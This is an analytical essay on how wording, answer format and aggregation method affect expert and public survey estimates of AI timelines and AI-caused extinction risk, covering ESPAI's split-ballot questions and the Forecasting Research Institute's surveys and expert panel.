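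The 19-year figure is some evidence against FAOL's 93 years, but it does little to show that HLMI's 24 is right. The method probably gives dates that are too late, because it assumes steady progress, while 60% of respondents said that their area had sped up. But each projection concerns one area, such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning. HLMI and FAOL both require machines to succeed at everything, so they should arrive later than the typical area reaches human level, perhaps much later. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level performance overall, and argue only that it would be surprising if most people's areas got there very much earlier.

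### One number or two

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six of them gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but if the six that gave one date had been equally likely to give either, all six would have given HLMI only about 1.6% of the time. The press has done the same, as in the PYMNTS headline about the journal version, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

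The organisers have contributed to this. The summary in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave 2059 for HLMI and noted that the figure left out the FAOL answers, which AI Impacts had not yet analysed. AI Impacts warned that its HLMI figure was probably low compared with an overall estimate, but people who quote such figures rarely include warnings of this kind.

Adamczewski addresses the difference by pooling the answers to both questions. He resamples the FAOL answers, which are fewer, so that HLMI and FAOL have equal weight, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

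Those dates also depend on his use of the median of the individual curves, where the organisers use the mean. Suppose five people give an event chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 95% by some year. The mean is 38% and the median is 5%. For a later year they say 0%, 40%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 67% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so its curve is steeper and implies more certainty. The effect is strong for FAOL because the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one cluster near zero and another near one. It explains why the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the mean does for either question. Adamczewski puts those 80% dates under the mean at 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL.

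Neither method is clearly right. A convinced minority can move the mean forecast, while the median doesn't reflect how far that minority is from everyone else. Adamczewski chose the median largely for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He reports very low confidence that the median is an improvement and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions.

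The practical argument for pooling is that people will remember one number whatever the organisers publish, and that two separate results let them pick the one that suits them. Adamczewski adds that the organisers already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to that too.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The two answer formats certainly concern the same event, since the definition does not change, but it is disputed whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither. If they had the same event in mind, the pooled figure is a compromise between two inconsistent answers, and equal weights only avoid choosing between them. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable.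 He advises against quoting a single year and would rather say that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

Giving both original dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, takes hardly more space than giving a pooled range. It also lets readers see the disagreement between the two forecasts, which a pooled range makes look like ordinary uncertainty about timing.

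## How wording changes estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations arguably concern different events, so the gap between their answers is hard to interpret. Its questions about human extinction allow a stricter test of wording effects, because one version covers only some of the outcomes included in another. Respondents should never give the narrower version a higher probability, but in 2023 its estimate was higher.

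### Three versions of the extinction question

Each respondent received one of three versions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause they named or the time they allowed. Grace and colleagues found the following in 2023:

| Cause of the catastrophe | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
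|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The 100-year version drew lower estimates than the first, as it should, since it leaves out later catastrophes. The control version should have come out lower too. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end in extinction, but there are others, such as people using AI to design weapons. For anyone with consistent beliefs,

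P(catastrophe through loss of control) ≤ P(catastrophe through AI advances)

The mean for loss of control was instead 3.2 points higher. The answers had a standard deviation of 26 points in the loss-of-control version and 23 in the general one, so the standard error of the gap is √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321), or about 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 5.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Making three comparisons among the three versions makes a chance gap more likely, but tripling that probability to allow for this still leaves it at about 2%.

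The medians exaggerate the effect. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents answer differently. Here the share answering at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median. That four-point rise has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it could be due to chance. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, according to AI Impacts, but only 149 and 162 people answered those versions. With groups that small, the standard error of the difference in means would be nearly 3 points, too large to confirm a 3-point gap.

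### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

Psychologists have found the same pattern with other events. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but it got higher estimates. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of.

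Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, support theory, in 1994. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, s(A). The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

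Breaking a description into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to bring more evidence to mind, so the parts together have at least as much support (s) as the whole: s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Suppose "AI advances cause a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no such catastrophe" has 9, which gives a probability of 10%. If "loss of control" has a support of 0.8 and "all other AI causes" has 0.6, each against the same 9, people asked about them separately would answer 8.2% and 6.3%. These add up to more than 14%, compared with 10% for the whole.

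ESPAI's result goes further, because a single part got a higher estimate than the whole. Support theory allows this but does not require it. It can happen when the named cause brings to mind a vivid chain of events and the general description brings to mind nothing in particular. If loss of control had a support of 1.2 in the example above, it alone would get 11.8%.

The survey can't establish that unpacking explains the result. Some respondents may have read the control version as asking how likely a catastrophe is if humans prove unable to control advanced AI. They could consistently give a higher answer to that question. The control version also replaced "AI advances" with "advanced AI systems", which may suggest more powerful machines. A fourth version could help by asking about "AI advances" and then listing loss of control, misuse and other causes. Respondents would have little reason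 to read that as conditional on losing control. If its estimates matched or exceeded those of the control version, unpacking would be the better explanation.

Almost everyone in the survey also answered a related question, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with means of 14% to 19% in the table. This fits support theory, since naming four alternatives should lower estimates for the worst outcome. The comparison is looser than the split ballot because this question came earlier in the survey. Its other differences should, if anything, have raised the answers, because respondents assumed HLMI would exist and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment.

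Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three versions as "mostly consistent". That is fair if the question is whether AI researchers as a group take the risk seriously, because each version produced a median of at least 5%. AI Impacts also argues that, since the three groups are random samples of the same population, a median of 5% for a catastrophe within 100 years implies a median of at least 5% with no time limit.

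The argument works for the question with a time limit but not for the one about loss of control. By the same logic, a median of 10% for loss of control would imply a median of at least 10% for AI advances in general, but the median among people who answered the general question was 5%. If naming a specific cause raised the estimate, that estimate can't serve as a minimum for the general risk.

### A change that made no detectable difference

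Another split in the 2023 survey had no visible effect. The organisers defined AI safety research and gave examples of it before asking how much society should prioritise it. Half the respondents saw the four examples from earlier rounds, and the other half also saw a fifth, about biases in AI. The difference in their answers was −0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564), and Grace and colleagues combined the two groups.

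With 1,329 respondents split evenly, the standard error is about 2/√1,329, or 0.055 standard deviations, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.08. This rules out a large effect. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, the extra example moved the average by at most a seventh of a point. But the 3.2-percentage-point gap between the extinction questions is only about 0.13 standard deviations, so an effect of that size in the negative direction would still fit the data.

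The change was also mild. A fifth example adds little to a definition that already has four, and someone who wants more safety research has no obvious reason to change their mind on learning that it includes work on bias. The result shows that this edit was harmless, which helps when comparing 2023 with earlier rounds, but it gives little evidence about whether removing all the examples would change the answers.

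### Percentages and "1 in X"

A survey of the public produced a far larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, the forecasters were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute also surveyed college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, on some of the same questions. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

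The 912 graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimates were:

| Human extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
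|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are close to a million. Sampling error could not account for that, but several things changed at once. The later survey asked for odds instead of percentages and included the examples, and its respondents had met the subject before. The comparison also lacks the main safeguard of a split ballot, because the two surveys were not given to random halves of one sample.

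Each change could have contributed. Someone who thinks extinction "very unlikely" may type 1 or 2 when asked for a percentage and a million when asked to complete "1 in", without having a precise figure in mind either time. The lightning example may have anchored people to tiny probabilities, which would make the later answers worse, or it may have taught them how small a probability can be, which would make those answers better.

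A factorial experiment could separate the effect of the format from that of the examples by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. Two more groups could see only examples of common events, such as rolling a six. If estimates rose with common examples and fell with rare ones, anchoring would be the likely cause.

The graduates' views about the relative size of the risks barely changed. The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half in the second. The graduates may have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers but no settled idea of how likely any of them is.

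### Whether the same could be true of AI researchers

If the researchers in ESPAI think about small probabilities as the graduates do, the percentage scale could have produced their median of 5%. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, answered this objection in the AI Impacts FAQ in 2025. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and it would be odd if answers of 10% or 50% stood for tiny probabilities too.

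That is a good answer to the rounding objection, and a rough calculation supports it for the mean. In the general version of the extinction question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If they had all meant practically zero, the mean would fall by less than 5.3 points, from 16.2% to no lower than about 11%. But the median would fall to practically zero, because those respondents are a majority. Doubts about small answers therefore affect the 5% median that AI Impacts puts forward more than they affect the mean.

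Grace's argument is weaker against the possibility that the format shapes the estimate. The graduates first gave a median of 2% for AI, and the same sample later answered 1 in 30 million, even though 2% is not an obvious rounding of that figure either. Respondents with only a vague sense of danger have no existing number to round, so they construct one when asked, and a percentage scale has few familiar values below 1%.

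Grace also points out that people who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who have not. If reflection on rare events reliably cut estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands, some of these people should already have lowered theirs. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the 5% estimate being fragile. People who find the risk alarming have more reason to think about it, so their higher estimates may have come before the thinking. Thinking about AI also doesn't necessarily involve comparing its risk with that of rare events such as lightning strikes.

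The reply ends with two valid points. To Grace's knowledge, the effect had appeared only once, and even a robust effect would not show which format gives the better estimate. There seems to have been no replication with AI researchers since. The tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%, did not take the follow-up survey. Grace and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge and quantitative training may make AI researchers less susceptible. This is likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker than the graduates' would still cut an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

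ESPAI could settle much of this with little effort. Suppose 300 researchers answered in percentages and another 300 in odds, with no examples, and individual answers had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The 95% interval for the ratio between typical answers in the two formats would extend only about a factor of two in either direction.

### The 2025 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started an ongoing survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

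In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The survey offered no option with less progress. Bouchard argued that this range could anchor respondents, leading them to treat the slow scenario as the least progress that could reasonably happen.

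The second objection was that the institute had reported the 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress, when it was the share of votes they predicted for it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, nearly twice the expert's probability. The two figures are sure to match only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right. At least one forecaster on the panel later admitted misunderstanding the question.

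One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" lets people choose the slow scenario even if they expect less progress, and that other survey questions cover a wider range of outcomes. The author also said that asking about other panelists produces a forecast the institute can later score and reward. Some people had complained that the slow scenario had already happened, the opposite of Bouchard's view. The institute did accept the criticism of its reporting. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

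The correction fixes the description of the result but not the suspected anchoring. The author mentioned that the team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but nothing in the exchange indicates that the institute randomly assigned panelists to different wordings of this question. With a single wording, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the 28% for slow progress reflects what experts already believed or is several points away from what they would have said with a lower option available.

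A defender of the survey argued that 28% was too low for most respondents to have seen the slow scenario as a very high bar. Bouchard replied that a defender could have used a high figure just as well, by saying that respondents had not been swayed by the framing. Comparing the answers with answers to other questions is a better check, but those questions also differ in content, so a mismatch would have more than one explanation.

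A split ballot would need only one more version, with a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If the expected votes for the two slowest scenarios together came to about 28%, the original range probably did little to bias the answers. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference between versions would be about 2 points either way for the panel's 1,400 members of the public. For its 60 superforecasters, it would be about 10 points either way, too wide to detect anything but a large effect.

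The report's author said the panel would include tests of framing, with results to follow. The survey can still track changes in opinion wherever it repeats a question word for word, because a constant bias from the wording would largely cancel out when waves are compared, though it would remain in each wave's figures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups expected more impact from AI in the April and May 2026 wave than they had nine months earlier.
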